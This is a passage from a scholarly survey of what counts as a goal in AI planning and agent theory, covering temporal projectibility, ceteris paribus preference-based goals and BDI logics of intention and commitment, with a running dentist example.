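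An argument about "*P* or *Q*" shows why the principle cannot apply to every proposition. Let *P* be "the surgery is open" and *Q* be an unrelated proposition, "the patient has won the lottery". The patient knows that the surgery was open at time 0 and finds it closed at time 100. At time 200, the older observation gives a reason of strength 0.64 to think the surgery is open, and the newer one gives a reason of strength 0.81 to think it is closed. The newer reason is stronger, so the patient should conclude that the surgery is closed.

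But if the surgery was open at time 0, then "the surgery is open or the patient has won the lottery" was also true at time 0. Projecting this disjunction to time 200 gives a reason of strength 0.64 to believe it, and no evidence opposes it. Since the surgery is presumably closed by then, the patient can conclude that they have won the lottery. The disjunction was true at time 0 only because the surgery was open, so nothing supports it once the surgery is presumed closed. Myers and Smith presented an example with the same structure in 1988.

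"The patient is at the dentist's or a dentist is visiting" has the same defect. It is true after the journey only because the patient is at the surgery, so there is no reason to expect it to remain true once the patient goes home. Pollock therefore lets a planner work backwards only from goals that are temporally projectible, meaning that once they are true, they can reasonably be expected to stay true. The planner must then keep the definite subgoal "the patient is at the dentist's", which lets it find the fault. The restriction applies even to the null plan. If a goal is true now and the agent wants it to be true this evening, doing nothing relies on a prediction that the goal will stay true, which may be wrong.

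An agent may still want something disjunctive, such as having some box at a particular place. For such goals, Pollock adds a rule that lets the planner achieve a goal by achieving something that implies it. Moving one particular box there is enough, and the plan depends on where that box is. But the rule brings back the problem of too many relevant candidates, because a goal *G* follows from "*G* and *P*" for every proposition *P*, and the planner should not consider them all. Pollock calls the unrestricted rule "a computational nightmare". The planner needs the rule only for the first step when working backward from the final goal, but even there the rule requires further limits, which Pollock does not supply.

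According to Pollock, the conjunction of two projectible propositions is also projectible, but disjunctions often are not, and neither are some negations. "The ball is red" seems to be projectible, but "the ball is not red" amounts to the disjunction "the ball is blue, or green, or yellow, and so on". Suppose the ball was blue this morning and someone has since repainted it. Its being blue was the only reason to think it was not red, and after the repainting that reason no longer supports any expectation about its colour.

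These are observations about particular cases. Pollock says he has no general criterion of temporal projectibility and knows of no good theory of it in the literature. He calls constructing one an unsolved philosophical problem. A designer who adopts the restriction therefore has to judge each doubtful proposition separately.

### Restricting goals to literals

Most planners avoid this problem by allowing only literals and conjunctions of literals as goals, which greatly reduces the number of trivial goals. The dentist example has 27 such goals. Eight hold at the start, the patient can achieve another ten by acting, and nine are impossible. Compared with allowing any proposition, the share of impossible goals rises from an eighth to a third, and the share that already hold falls from a half to less than a third. The second share keeps falling as the model grows, because *n* fluents give 3ⁿ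 goals, of which 2ⁿ hold at the start. With ten fluents, it is under 2 per cent.

Restricting goals to conjunctions of literals also keeps the easy test of relevance and excludes "C₂ or C₃". *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans*, Pollock's report on an experimental planner, keeps the restriction and calls it the standard assumption.

Pollock nevertheless rejects the rule as a general solution, because a modeller can give any proposition a name. In the enlarged dentist example, let *drillable* be a new fluent that is true whenever the patient is at the dentist's or a dentist is visiting. *Drillable* satisfies the rule because it is a single literal, even though it is the same proposition as before. A modeller could do this for all 256 propositions of the original example, which would make each a permissible goal.

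A defender of literals could fairly reply that the mistake now lies in the model. Unlisted fluents keep their old values, so a STRIPS entry for feeding the cat that leaves out *drillable* implies that the patient can still have the tooth drilled after going home. That is normally false, and a careful modeller would have noticed. But then the restriction to literals works only when the modeller has chosen the fluents well and traced every action's effects on them, and the grammar of the goal contributes little.

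Pollock also considers requiring that each basic formula express a logically simple proposition. Many philosophers hold that only sentences have logical form. If so, a proposition is neither simple nor complex in itself. This is clearly true if a proposition is a set of states, since differently worded sentences can express the same set. Even if some propositions are simple, not all of those are projectible. "The time is now 3 p.m." looks simple, but its truth now is no reason to expect it to be true in an hour. Literals also include negations, and the negation of a simple, projectible proposition may not be projectible, as with the red ball.

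The restriction also excludes legitimate goals and subgoals. A law of nature has a complex logical form but is as stable as anything can be. If it is a law that everything with property *F* also has property *G*, an agent that wants an object to have *G* can plan to give it *F*. Pollock concludes that projectibility depends on what a proposition means and that syntactic rules cannot capture it. In *Planning Agents*, however, Pollock had described projectibility as a syntactic constraint meant mainly to exclude disjunctions.

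### Grue and the choice of fluents

Pollock traces the problem of projectibility to Nelson Goodman, who showed that inductive reasoning doesn't work equally well for all properties. Goodman's best-known example is the invented colour word *grue*. In a version suited to planning, an object is grue before some fixed future date if it is green, and after that date if it is blue. An emerald is now both green and grue.

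The philosopher Eric Lormand suggested that words like *grue* would cause trouble for planners, and Richmond Thomason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agrees that they would if modellers admitted them as fluents. A planner assumes that fluents keep their values unless an action changes them. If *green* and *grue* are both fluents, the emerald should stay green after the date in grue's definition, but it should also stay grue, which means turning blue without anyone touching it. The rule gives no reason to prefer either prediction, so the model allows both futures.

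A fluent can be contrived and still be easy to model. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while Fodor's refrigerator is running. Switching on the refrigerator turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, but Thomason reports that modellers can formalize this easily. Whether particles are fridgeons depends on whether the refrigerator is running, and the rule of persistence gives the right answer about the refrigerator. *Grue* is different because the emerald would have to really change to stay grue.

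Thomason considers the difficulty real but peripheral, because no realistic model would include *grue*. Modellers choose a small number of fluents that matter for the task, and they do not assume that every logical combination of fluents is also a fluent. Ernest Davis's 1990 textbook chapter *Automating Common Sense* describes a similar practice, in which a reasoning program works with a *microworld*, an idealized model containing only the entities and relations relevant to the program.

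That describes what competent modellers do without explaining how they do it. Thomason adds that a systematic account of how to choose fluents, if anyone had one, would have to require them to be projectable in Goodman's sense. Such an account would therefore need the criterion that Pollock could not provide. The view that a goal is a desire has a related difficulty, since it makes goals depend on the attributes chosen to describe outcomes.

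Pollock also doubts that anyone can choose which effects to list before planning starts. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, and no sensible modeller would normally include this effect. But if the cat is balanced on a board that will collapse under a little more weight, the plan has to include moving the cat or strengthening the board. The choice depends on the problem, and Pollock argues that it is generally impossible to make without first solving the problem. People manage by reasoning about consequences as they become relevant, and Pollock wanted artificial agents to do the same.

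Even a complete theory of projectibility would leave two of the difficulties unsolved. First, "Doing *A* would result in *G*" is often a stable fact, since a door that would open if pushed at noon will usually still open if pushed at one o'clock. A planner restricted to projectible subgoals could therefore still treat every action as relevant. Second, stability doesn't make something a goal. "The surgery is on the high street" is true, likely to remain true, and satisfied by the null plan, but the patient isn't trying to achieve it. A definition of goals has to mention something about the patient, such as what the patient wants, to exclude it.

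## The view that a goal is a desire

On the view that a goal is a desire, a proposition is an agent's goal only if the agent prefers it to be true. The patient doesn't care which street the surgery is on, so its being on the high street isn't one of the patient's goals. Most propositions fail this test, even if they are easy to achieve or stay true for a long time. The view also lets goals conflict. The patient can want a filled tooth and want to avoid pain, though no plan in the dentist example provides both. In classical planning, the two together would be a single impossible goal.

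Wellman and Doyle make this view precise using decision theory, which represents preferences as an order over outcomes. For outcomes ω and ω′, ω ≿ ω′ means that the agent finds ω at least as desirable as ω′, and ω ≻ ω′ means that the agent strictly prefers ω to ω′. They assume that the agent can compare any two outcomes and that the comparisons are transitive. They don't need to assign a number to how good each outcome is.

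### Why a goal outcome can be worse

Wellman and Doyle argue against the simplest definition, that γ is a goal if the agent prefers every outcome in which γ holds to every outcome in which it fails. Their example is a hungry monkey with the goal *has-bananas*. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas can differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. A monkey with no bananas and a winning ticket may be better off than one with a poor banana and an injury.

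Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that the definition does even worse with several goals. Suppose "the tooth is filled" and "no pain" are both goals in this sense. A painful filling must be at least as good as an unfilled tooth without pain, because only the first includes a filling. But the reverse must also hold, because only the second is free of pain. The definition therefore requires the patient to be indifferent between them, even if the patient actually prefers one. With any number of logically independent goals, the definition allows only three grades of outcome: all goals achieved, some achieved, or none achieved, so achieving nine goals out of ten is no better than achieving one.

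When people state a preference, they usually mean only that it holds *all else equal*, or *ceteris paribus*. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2009) recalls saying, while choosing a living-room table, that a round table is better than a square one. This meant that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (2021) attributes this idea of preference to the philosopher G. H. von Wright.

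### The definition

To say what "all else" covers, Wellman and Doyle use a *framing*, which describes each outcome by a list of attribute values and never gives two outcomes the same list. One attribute records whether γ is true, and β stands for all the others. Then γ is a *goal* in that framing if

(γ, *b*) ≿ (¬γ, *b*)

for every value *b* of β such that both combinations describe possible outcomes. In words, if two outcomes differ in γ and agree in every other attribute, the one with γ is at least as good.

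An agent who is indifferent to γ passes this test for both γ and ¬γ. Wellman and Doyle therefore define a *strict goal* as a goal whose negation is not also a goal. The agent must then strictly prefer γ for at least one value of the other attributes, and never prefer ¬γ. A patient who is indifferent to where the surgery takes place has no strict goal about its location.

Suppose the patient in the dentist example ranks outcomes as follows, and doesn't care where they end up:

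1. a filled tooth without pain
2. a filled tooth with pain
3. an unfilled tooth without pain
4. an unfilled tooth with pain.

If the attributes are the three fluents, the test for *filled* requires four comparisons, one for each combination of *at-dentist* and *pain*. The filled tooth is preferred in all four, so *filled* is a strict goal. "No pain" is also a strict goal, but *at-dentist* is not.

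Doyle and colleagues extend the test to any logical formula by holding fixed only the fluents that the formula doesn't depend on. For this patient, 20 of the 256 propositions are then strict desires, compared with 224 that the patient can achieve. The 20 still include some odd cases, such as "The tooth is filled and the patient is at the dentist's", which passes because the test allows indifference about location. Nine of the 20 already hold at the start, so a strict desire may require no action.

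The test also depends on outcomes that the patient cannot reach. No two of the three reachable states differ only in *filled*, so if the model contained only those states, there would be no pair to compare and a filled tooth would not be a strict goal. Doyle and colleagues argue that a planner shouldn't have to express preferences over outcomes it knows to be impossible. Following that advice here would remove the goal that explains why the patient goes to the dentist.

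*Modal Logic for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* distinguishes two readings of *ceteris paribus*, "all else equal" and "all other things being normal". Fillings normally hurt in the dentist example, so on the second reading the patient would compare a painful filling with a painless unfilled tooth. This comparison is closer to the choice the patient faces, but it mixes the desire for a filling with beliefs about what fillings involve.

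*Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), a paper on a logic for reasoning from limited evidence, distinguishes having "not G" as a goal from having G as an *anti-goal*, something to avoid. In that logic, evidence that the absence of G leads to what the agent wants differs from evidence that G leads away from it. Wellman and Doyle's definition doesn't separate the two, because it only compares an outcome with G to one without. Their definition does separate wanting "not G" from lacking the goal G, as their next example shows.

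### How the choice of attributes changes the goals

Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. This person also prefers to stay out of the rain and prefers the dog to have no fleas. If the attributes are whether the person is wearing a raincoat, whether they are out in the rain, and whether the dog has fleas, then staying out of the rain and having a flea-free dog are goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because the preference between them depends on whether the person is out in the rain.

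We can now replace *q* with two attributes, "raincoat and no rain" and "no raincoat and no rain". The table omits the dog because it doesn't affect the argument.

| Outcome | Raincoat | Raincoat and no rain | No raincoat and no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
| No raincoat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Raincoat, out of the rain | yes | yes | no |
| No raincoat, out of the rain | no | no | yes |

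The test compares the first two outcomes because they differ only in the raincoat column, and the person prefers the one with the raincoat. It doesn't compare the last two, which differ in every column. Wearing a raincoat is now a strict goal, although the person's preferences haven't changed. Two attributes about being in the rain, "raincoat and rain" and "no raincoat and rain", would instead make *not* wearing one a strict goal.

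Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 2 generalizes this. A framing is *exact* if every combination of attribute values describes some outcome. If neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in an exact framing, then either the agent is neutral about γ in every framing, or γ is a strict goal in one framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another. Neither of those framings needs a redundant attribute, meaning one whose value the other attributes determine.

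The proposition mentions only "some framing", but the sentence introducing it is about exact framings, and the restriction to exact framings is necessary. For example, an agent might prefer every outcome with a filled tooth to every outcome without one. If an extra attribute gives each outcome its own name, no two outcomes agree on everything else, so neither *filled* nor its negation is a strict goal. Yet an unfilled tooth cannot be a strict goal for this agent in any framing.

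Wellman and Doyle's definitions don't guarantee their conclusion that a goal in one exact framing is a goal in all framings. Suppose a patient would rather have a painless unfilled tooth than a painful filling, and we replace *pain* with an attribute *match*, which is true when *filled* and *pain* have the same value. The new framing is also exact, since *filled* and *match* together determine *pain*. But changing *filled* while *match* stays fixed changes *pain* as well. The test now compares a painful filling with a painless unfilled tooth, which the patient prefers. So a filled tooth is a goal in the original framing but not in the new one.

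The conclusion does hold for a new framing if any two outcomes that agree on the new framing's other attributes also agree on the exact framing's other attributes. *Match* breaks this condition. It is a contrived property, like *grue*, that a sensible modeller would leave out, but the definition of a goal doesn't exclude it.

Some of this dependence is reasonable. In Doyle and colleagues' account of the raincoat case, someone who knows they will be in the rain can ignore the dry outcomes, and then wearing a raincoat is a strict desire. They prove that whenever a proposition isn't a desire, some restriction on the possible outcomes makes its negation a strict desire. Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to make the raincoat goal less sensitive to the description. The designer can build the condition into the goal ("if I am in the rain, I am wearing a raincoat"), apply the goal only to outcomes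 with rain, or find a more basic goal, such as "I am dry". The more basic goal explains why the person wants the raincoat, so finding it requires someone to know that reason.

### Splitting a goal into parts

Planners usually plan for each part of a goal separately. In Pollock's example of lighting a fire, the planner plans separately for the match and the tinder. Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 4 shows that the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves.

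Doyle and colleagues give a preference order that shows why:

{*p*, *q*} ≻ {¬*p*, ¬*q*} ≻ {*p*, ¬*q*} ≻ {¬*p*, *q*}.

Suppose a traveller needs an outward ticket and a return ticket for a trip, and neither is refundable. The traveller would most like to have both tickets and would rather have neither than only one, which would waste money. Having both tickets is a strict desire, but having an outward ticket is not, because the traveller would rather not have one without a return ticket. A planner that treats each ticket as a separate goal may buy the outward ticket, find the return flight full, and leave the traveller worse off than before.

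Disjunctions have the same problem. Once a friend has agreed to drive, a traveller may still desire "a taxi or a lift from the friend" without desiring "a taxi".

Combining goals yields a goal more reliably than splitting them does. By Proposition 4, if γ is a goal, then "γ and γ′" and "γ or γ′" are goals in suitably chosen framings. In other framings, a combination can fail to be a goal, even if γ and γ′ are both goals in an exact framing.

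Planners can still split goals, and can hardly avoid doing so. Wellman and Doyle point out that extra assumptions can justify this, for example that the agent's preference about each part doesn't depend on the other. The tickets violate that assumption. A defender of ordinary planning could also say that a subgoal isn't meant to be desirable in itself. The planner adopts "I have an outward ticket" because the trip needs it, and a definition based on desire leaves out that reason.

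### How desires become goals

People have many desires that they never act on. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015) gives the example of Alice, who on Saturdays prefers visiting John to visiting her parents, and visiting her parents to watching a film. If she believes John is away, visiting her parents becomes her goal, even though her preferences have not changed. Her goal therefore depends on her beliefs as well as her desires.

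Alice needs only one belief to tell which of her desires are practical, but often an agent can find this out only by trying to plan. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, describes someone planning a holiday with a list of places to visit. While working out the details, the traveller finds that getting to them all would cost too much and take up too much of the holiday, and so visits fewer places. Thomason concludes that choosing goals has to be part of planning.

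Thomason calls immediate desires *wishes* and the ones that survive as practical goals *wants*. The formal system represents both beliefs and wishes as *defaults*, rules that yield a conclusion unless something blocks it. When defaults conflict, they can support several sets of conclusions, called *extensions*, and the agent chooses one.

Beliefs have to override wishes. Otherwise, a hiker who expects rain, and expects to get wet if it rains, could conclude that they will stay dry because they want to. Even when beliefs take priority, some wishful thinking is still possible. A person who would like decaffeinated coffee, and who believes they can have it only if the café has some, could conclude that the café has some. Thomason therefore adds actions to the system and keeps an extension only if everything in it, including the goals achieved, follows from the agent's beliefs and the steps of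 the plan. This lets a wish determine what the agent aims at without counting as evidence that the agent will achieve it.

The system doesn't always determine what to do. If the wet hiker can change clothes only by walking two more hours to get home, the system produces one extension in which the hiker gets dry and another in which they avoid the walk. Thomason leaves the choice to a comparison of the drawbacks, and doubts that formal methods for weighing them would resolve this case satisfactorily.

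Wassel and Thomason, in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, look at an earlier stage, where a goal first arises. In their account, desires and perceived opportunities produce *provisional goals*, planning finds ways to achieve them, and an evaluation of the plans decides which become intentions. One example goes through these steps:

1. A traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds no toothpaste. A standing desire to brush their teeth at bedtime, together with the knowledge that brushing requires toothpaste, produces a desire for toothpaste.
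2. The traveller considers buying some, but doesn't know where the shops are and has no time to find out. The plan fails, and this produces a new desire to know where a drugstore is.
3. On the way to an appointment, the traveller passes a drugstore. This satisfies the new desire, so the traveller returns to the plan and buys toothpaste.

Wassel and Thomason argue that ordinary subgoals cannot explain this. In the theories of intention they discuss, an agent adopts subgoals as intentions only as part of a complete plan, and the traveller had no complete plan when the drugstore came into view. The desire left over from the failed plan makes the drugstore an opportunity.

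Wassel and Thomason's logic is less suited to compromise. A dieter who wants cheesecake as much as they want to keep to their diet might sensibly choose a low-calorie dessert. The logic yields one extension with the cheesecake and another with the diet, but none with the low-calorie dessert, because the dieter has no desire for it. Wassel and Thomason leave this as an open problem that may require a different treatment of desire.

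### Values and the need for goals

Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* defines a goal as a type of situation that the agent values and believes will not, or may not, come about unless the agent intervenes. Under the second condition, the nine desires already satisfied at the start of the dentist example are not goals if the patient expects them to stay satisfied without any action. Staying out of pain could still become a goal if the patient expected something to threaten it.

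An agent that can value outcomes might seem not to need goals, since it could choose the plan with the best results. Pollock gives an example in which a plan's value differs from the value of the goal it achieves. You want a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend will give you one if you first eat a dill pickle. The plan achieves the goal, but ice cream is much less enjoyable after a pickle, so the plan has to be judged on everything it brings about.

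Pollock answers that judging every plan this way is impossible in practice. Some planning methods work out the best action for every possible state, without using goals. But with only 300 two-valued variables, there are about 10⁹⁰ states, a trillion times the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Goals make the search manageable by directing the agent towards features of the world that it can change and that tend to make things better. A plan that achieves a valued goal is probably worth considering, unless its drawbacks outweigh the goal's value.

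Pollock makes a similar argument about how an agent could store its preferences. A complete ranking of combinations of 150 valued features would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries. If the agent stores a numerical value for each feature and normally adds the values up, it needs only about 300 entries, plus special entries for exceptions such as the value of ice cream after a pickle. Wellman and Doyle need only an order of preference to define goals, but an agent that uses their definition still needs a compact way to work out what it prefers.

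Pollock ultimately bases value on how much the agent likes its situation, corrected for false beliefs about it, rather than on desires, because desires can be mistaken. Suppose someone has always wanted to travel abroad, then finds the flights tedious, the food unpleasant and the foreign languages frightening. It would be irrational for this person to go on wanting to travel as before. On Pollock's account, a desire works rather like a prediction that the agent will like something, and experience can show the prediction to be wrong. Wellman and Doyle's definition takes the preference order as given, so foreign travel would count as a goal for as long as the traveller preferred it.

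### What desires leave undecided

Wellman and Doyle acknowledge that a list of goals rarely determines what to do. A planner using only goals can rank one outcome at least as high as another only if the first satisfies every goal the second satisfies and the two agree on everything the goals don't cover. In the dentist example, with the goals *filled* and "no pain", this rule doesn't rank any two of the three reachable states. Staying at home differs from the other two in location, which no goal covers. Going to the dentist's without having the tooth drilled satisfies only "no pain", while having it drilled satisfies only *filled*.

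Information about how strong the preferences are could settle the choice, but it has to be added, because many numerical utility functions fit the same all-else-equal preferences. McGeachie and Doyle provide algorithms that turn a set of such preferences into one of these functions, for outcomes described by finitely many two-valued features. If a filling is worth 8 and pain −5, the patient should have the tooth drilled, and if a filling is worth 5 and pain −8, the patient should stay at home. A filled tooth and no pain are strict goals under both functions, so the decision depends on which function the conversion produces, and the patient's stated goals don't determine that.

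Achieving a goal can also make the agent worse off, as it does with the second set of numbers. The plan "go, drill" achieves the strict goal of a filled tooth and has a total value of −3, while the null plan has a value of 0. If drilling hurt only half the time, the plan's expected value would be 5 − 4 = 1, and the patient should go. Wellman and Doyle accept that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility, because it may change other things the agent cares about. This is a problem only for a planner that treats a goal as a sufficient reason to act. Pollock's agents use goals to find plans and then evaluate each plan by all its effects, including those on their other plans.

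Desiring something also doesn't commit an agent to it, and Wellman and Doyle deliberately left commitment out of their definition. Thomason gives the example of someone who would like a nap but intends to catch a plane. The intention rules out the nap, however tired the person is. Wassel and Thomason suggest representing commitment by giving adopted goals a higher priority than provisional ones. In their example, a computer scientist who already intends to attend a family reunion is invited to speak at a major conference on the same dates. The earlier intention counts in favour of the reunion, but the chance of professional advancement outweighs it. A higher priority makes a goal harder to displace, but a sufficiently strong new desire can still displace it. A theory of commitment also has to specify when the agent may give up a goal for other reasons, such as discovering that it is impossible,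 and raising the goal's priority doesn't specify this.

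## The view that a goal is what holds in the worlds an agent chooses

An agent's desires can conflict, but to act it has to settle on one way for things to go. On the third view, its goals are whatever is true in the courses of events it has settled on.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that agents decide in advance what to do for two reasons, which *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) summarizes. They don't have time to work out the best action at every moment, and they need to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. They therefore form intentions, resist reconsidering them, and use them to limit which other options they consider. For example, someone who has decided to drive to Amsterdam to give a lecture no longer has a reason to look at train timetables.

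Bratman also argued that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wanted to capture the roles Bratman gave intentions, but built intentions out of simpler notions. Meyer and colleagues call this surprising, given Bratman's argument.

### Choosing among possible worlds

Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out the theory in detail. A possible world is a single line of events, past and future. At each moment, an agent has a set *B* of belief worlds, which are the histories it thinks may be the actual one, and a set *G* of goal worlds, which are the histories it has chosen. Then

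- BEL *p* ("the agent believes *p*") holds if *p* is true in every world in *B*
- GOAL *p* ("the agent has the goal *p*") holds if *p* is true in every world in *G*.

*G* must contain at least one world, and every world in *G* must also be in *B*. Cohen and Levesque call this second requirement *realism*, because it stops the agent from choosing a history that it believes impossible.

The first of three direct consequences is that goals are consistent. *p* and "not *p*" are never both true in the same world, so an agent with at least one goal world cannot have both as goals. A patient who knows that fillings hurt also cannot have a painless filling as a goal, because no belief world contains one. Consistency applies to whole histories, so the patient can aim to be at the surgery at noon and at home by evening. Consistency also explains how an intention rules out other options, as in Thomason's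 example of the tired traveller. If every chosen world includes catching the plane, and a nap would mean missing it, no chosen world includes the nap.

Goals are also closed under logical consequence. If *p* implies *q*, then *q* is true in every world where *p* is true, so an agent with the goal *p* also has the goal *q*. The same holds if the agent merely believes that *p* implies *q*, because every goal world is a belief world.

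Finally, the agent's goals include everything it believes is inevitable. If the sun rises tomorrow in every world in *B*, it also rises in every world in *G*, so the sunrise is a goal. This sounds wrong if a goal is something to work towards. Among later writers, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger call the operator "choose", in a shorter paper with the same title as Creel's thesis, and Meyer and colleagues call it "prefer". Cohen and Levesque use GOAL to define narrower notions that are closer to the ordinary meaning of "goal".

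### From goals to intentions

The first of these is an *achievement goal*, which the agent believes to be false now and which becomes true later in every chosen world:

LATER *p* = ¬*p* ∧ ◇*p*

A-GOAL *p* = GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL ¬*p*.

This excludes logical truths and everything else the agent already believes. It doesn't exclude every inevitable event, because "the sun is up" passes the test at midnight.

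The definition counts a great many propositions as goals in the dentist example. Suppose the patient chooses the single history "go, drill", after which nothing changes. This history passes through every reachable state, so the patient's achievement goals are all 96 propositions that the patient can achieve only by acting. They include having a filled tooth and being at the dentist's, but also being in pain, and "the patient is at the dentist's or has a painless filling". By comparison, only 11 of the patient's strict desires were false at the start.

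A patient who leaves the timing open by also choosing "wait, go, drill" still has all 96 goals, because both histories pass through the same states.

The next notion adds commitment. A *persistent goal* is an achievement goal that the agent keeps at least until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. In symbols, P-GOAL *p* requires A-GOAL *p* now, and requires GOAL(LATER *p*) to continue until

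BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p*.

Whether an agent has a persistent goal now therefore depends partly on what it will do later. Creel points out that this means an agent may be wrong about its own commitments. If the patient carries out "go, drill" without a change of mind, all 96 achievement goals are also persistent goals, because the patient keeps each one until it comes true.

The notion is more selective when the patient's plans change. Suppose a travelling dentist fills the tooth before the patient sets out. The patient no longer chooses to go to the surgery, although they have never been there and could still go. Being at the surgery was therefore never a persistent goal.

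Being at the surgery was a subgoal, however, and the theory needs a way to describe subgoals. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) allows a persistent goal to have a reason *q*, and the agent may also give up the goal if it comes to believe that *q* is false. The patient's reason for the goal of being at the surgery can be "the tooth is unfilled", so the patient may drop the goal once the travelling dentist has filled the tooth.

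The reason for a goal is often another goal. Levesque and colleagues write such a reason as "the agent has the goal that *p* is true now or later". Once the patient believes the tooth is filled, "the tooth is filled now or later" is true in every belief world and so, under Cohen and Levesque's realism, in every goal world. The reason therefore still holds, and the patient is not allowed to drop the trip. Replacing "now or later" with LATER solves this problem.

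Persistent goals are not closed under logical consequence. A patient already in the dentist's chair can have the persistent goal "at the dentist's with a filled tooth" without having the persistent goal "at the dentist's", because the second is already true. An agent can also have the persistent goal "*p* or *q*" without having a persistent goal of either part.

An *intention* is a persistent goal about the agent's own actions. Cohen and Levesque define two kinds:

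- To intend an action *a* is to have the persistent goal of having just done *a*, after believing immediately beforehand that one was about to do it.
- To intend an outcome *p* is to have the persistent goal of having brought about *p* by some sequence of one's own actions. Beforehand, the agent must believe that some such sequence will bring about *p*, and must not have ruled out the one that it then performs.

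The travelling dentist's visit achieves the patient's persistent goal but does not carry out an intention, which preserves Doyle's distinction. The belief requirement also excludes doing something by accident. Levesque and colleagues strengthen this requirement, so that the agent must believe throughout the action that it is performing that action. They note that an agent could instead act at random and occasionally check whether it had done the action, but this would be less effective.

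### Separating choices from uncertainty

In Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent chooses among histories that can differ both in what the agent does and in facts the agent doesn't know. Suppose the patient isn't sure whether the dentist has an anaesthetic, and chooses only the belief worlds that contain a painless filling. "The dentist has an anaesthetic" is then true in every goal world, so it is one of the patient's goals, although the patient can't influence it.

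Rao and Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) separates these two kinds of difference. ("BDI" stands for beliefs, desires and intentions.) Each world is a tree with one past and a branching future. The branches represent the agent's options, and the agent considers several trees when it is unsure of the facts. A proposition about the future is *optional* if it holds along at least one branch and *inevitable* if it holds along all of them. Rao and Georgeff compare this with a decision tree, in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events.

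In their account, goals are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen and believes achievable. To ensure this, they require every belief tree to contain a goal tree, made by cutting off some of the belief tree's branches. They call this *strong realism*. Every goal tree must in turn contain an intention tree, usually made by cutting off more branches.

The patient who is unsure about the anaesthetic has two belief trees, one for each possibility, and each must contain a goal tree. The tree without an anaesthetic has no branch with a painless filling, so a painless filling cannot be the patient's goal. A filling can be the goal, because both trees have a branch that leads to one and the patient can remove the other branches. The patient only needs to believe that the filling is an option, not that it will happen.

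Rao and Georgeff also treat intention as a basic notion alongside belief and goal, as Bratman did. An agent that intends a single basic action attempts it, but may fail. The trees record successes and failures separately because a successful bank robbery, a failed one and no attempt all have different consequences.

Rao and Georgeff's main objection to Cohen and Levesque is that nobody should have to adopt an inevitable fact as a goal. An agent can believe that the earth will always be round without aiming at it. Strong realism allows for this because it requires a goal tree for every belief tree but permits extra goal trees that match no belief tree. If the earth is not round in one of these extra trees, its roundness is no longer a goal. Rao and Georgeff use the same device so that someone who wants a filling need not have pain as a goal.

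Adding goal trees only to remove unwanted goals weakens the idea that goals are what the agent has settled on. An added tree can be one that the agent believes impossible, and it is hard to see how the agent could have chosen it. Even with the added trees, logical truths remain goals, because they are true in every tree.

### Three realism constraints

*Heterogeneous BDI Agents I* (Fasli, 2001) compares three ways of connecting beliefs, desires (which serve as goals here) and intentions. The constraints on the corresponding sets of worlds, *B*, *D* and *I*, are as follows.

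| Constraint | Sets of worlds | What follows | Type of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong realism | *B* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *I* | Whatever the agent intends it desires, and whatever it desires it believes | Cautious |
| Realism | *I* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *B* | Whatever the agent believes it desires, and whatever it desires it intends | Enthusiastic |
| Weak realism | Any two of the sets share a world | The agent never intends or desires what it believes false, or intends what it desires to be false | Balanced |

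The conclusions reverse the set relations because a proposition counts only if it is true in every world in the set. Adding worlds to a set can rule out propositions but can't add any.

Strong realism would be absurd for simple histories, because an agent could desire only what it already believed would happen. Fasli therefore reads "believes" here as "believes to be achievable", which requires the branching trees. Cohen and Levesque's constraint counts as realism in this table, although Meyer and colleagues describe it as "strong".

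Weak realism requires only that the agent's attitudes be consistent with one another. The patient's goal worlds could be "go, drill" and an impossible history in which the filling is painless. A filled tooth is then a goal because it holds in both worlds, but neither pain nor its absence is a goal because each holds in only one. Under realism, the patient would have to remove the impossible history, and pain would become a goal.

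Fasli checks each constraint against nine conditions for rational agents drawn from Bratman and from Rao and Georgeff. One condition is that an agent may intend to do something without believing that it will. Weak realism meets all nine, while the other two constraints fail three each. Fasli doesn't conclude that one constraint suits every agent. An air-traffic controller should avoid risky decisions, whereas a share-trading agent has to take some risks. On this approach, a designer chooses how belief and goal are related, so the relation isn't a fixed part of what "goal" means.

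### When an agent may give up a goal

Rao and Georgeff don't build persistence into the definition of intention, so they can add different rules for when an agent gives up an intention. They describe three, which the table applies to a patient who intends to have a tooth filled.

| Commitment | The patient may give up the intention on |
|---|---|
| Blind | Believing that the tooth is filled |
| Single-minded | Believing that the tooth is filled, or no longer believing that a filling is an option |
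| Open-minded | Believing that the tooth is filled, or no longer having a filling as a goal |

A blindly committed patient keeps looking for a dentist even after learning that there are none left. A single-minded patient may stop on learning this. An open-minded patient may stop then too, or after deciding that the tooth isn't worth the trouble. An agent can mix the rules, for example by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means.

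Rao and Georgeff compare single-minded commitment with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, but the conditions for giving up differ slightly. A persistent goal lasts until the agent believes that success is impossible, whereas a single-minded agent may give up as soon as it stops believing that success is possible. A patient who is unsure whether any dentist is left may therefore give up if single-minded, but not if the goal is persistent.

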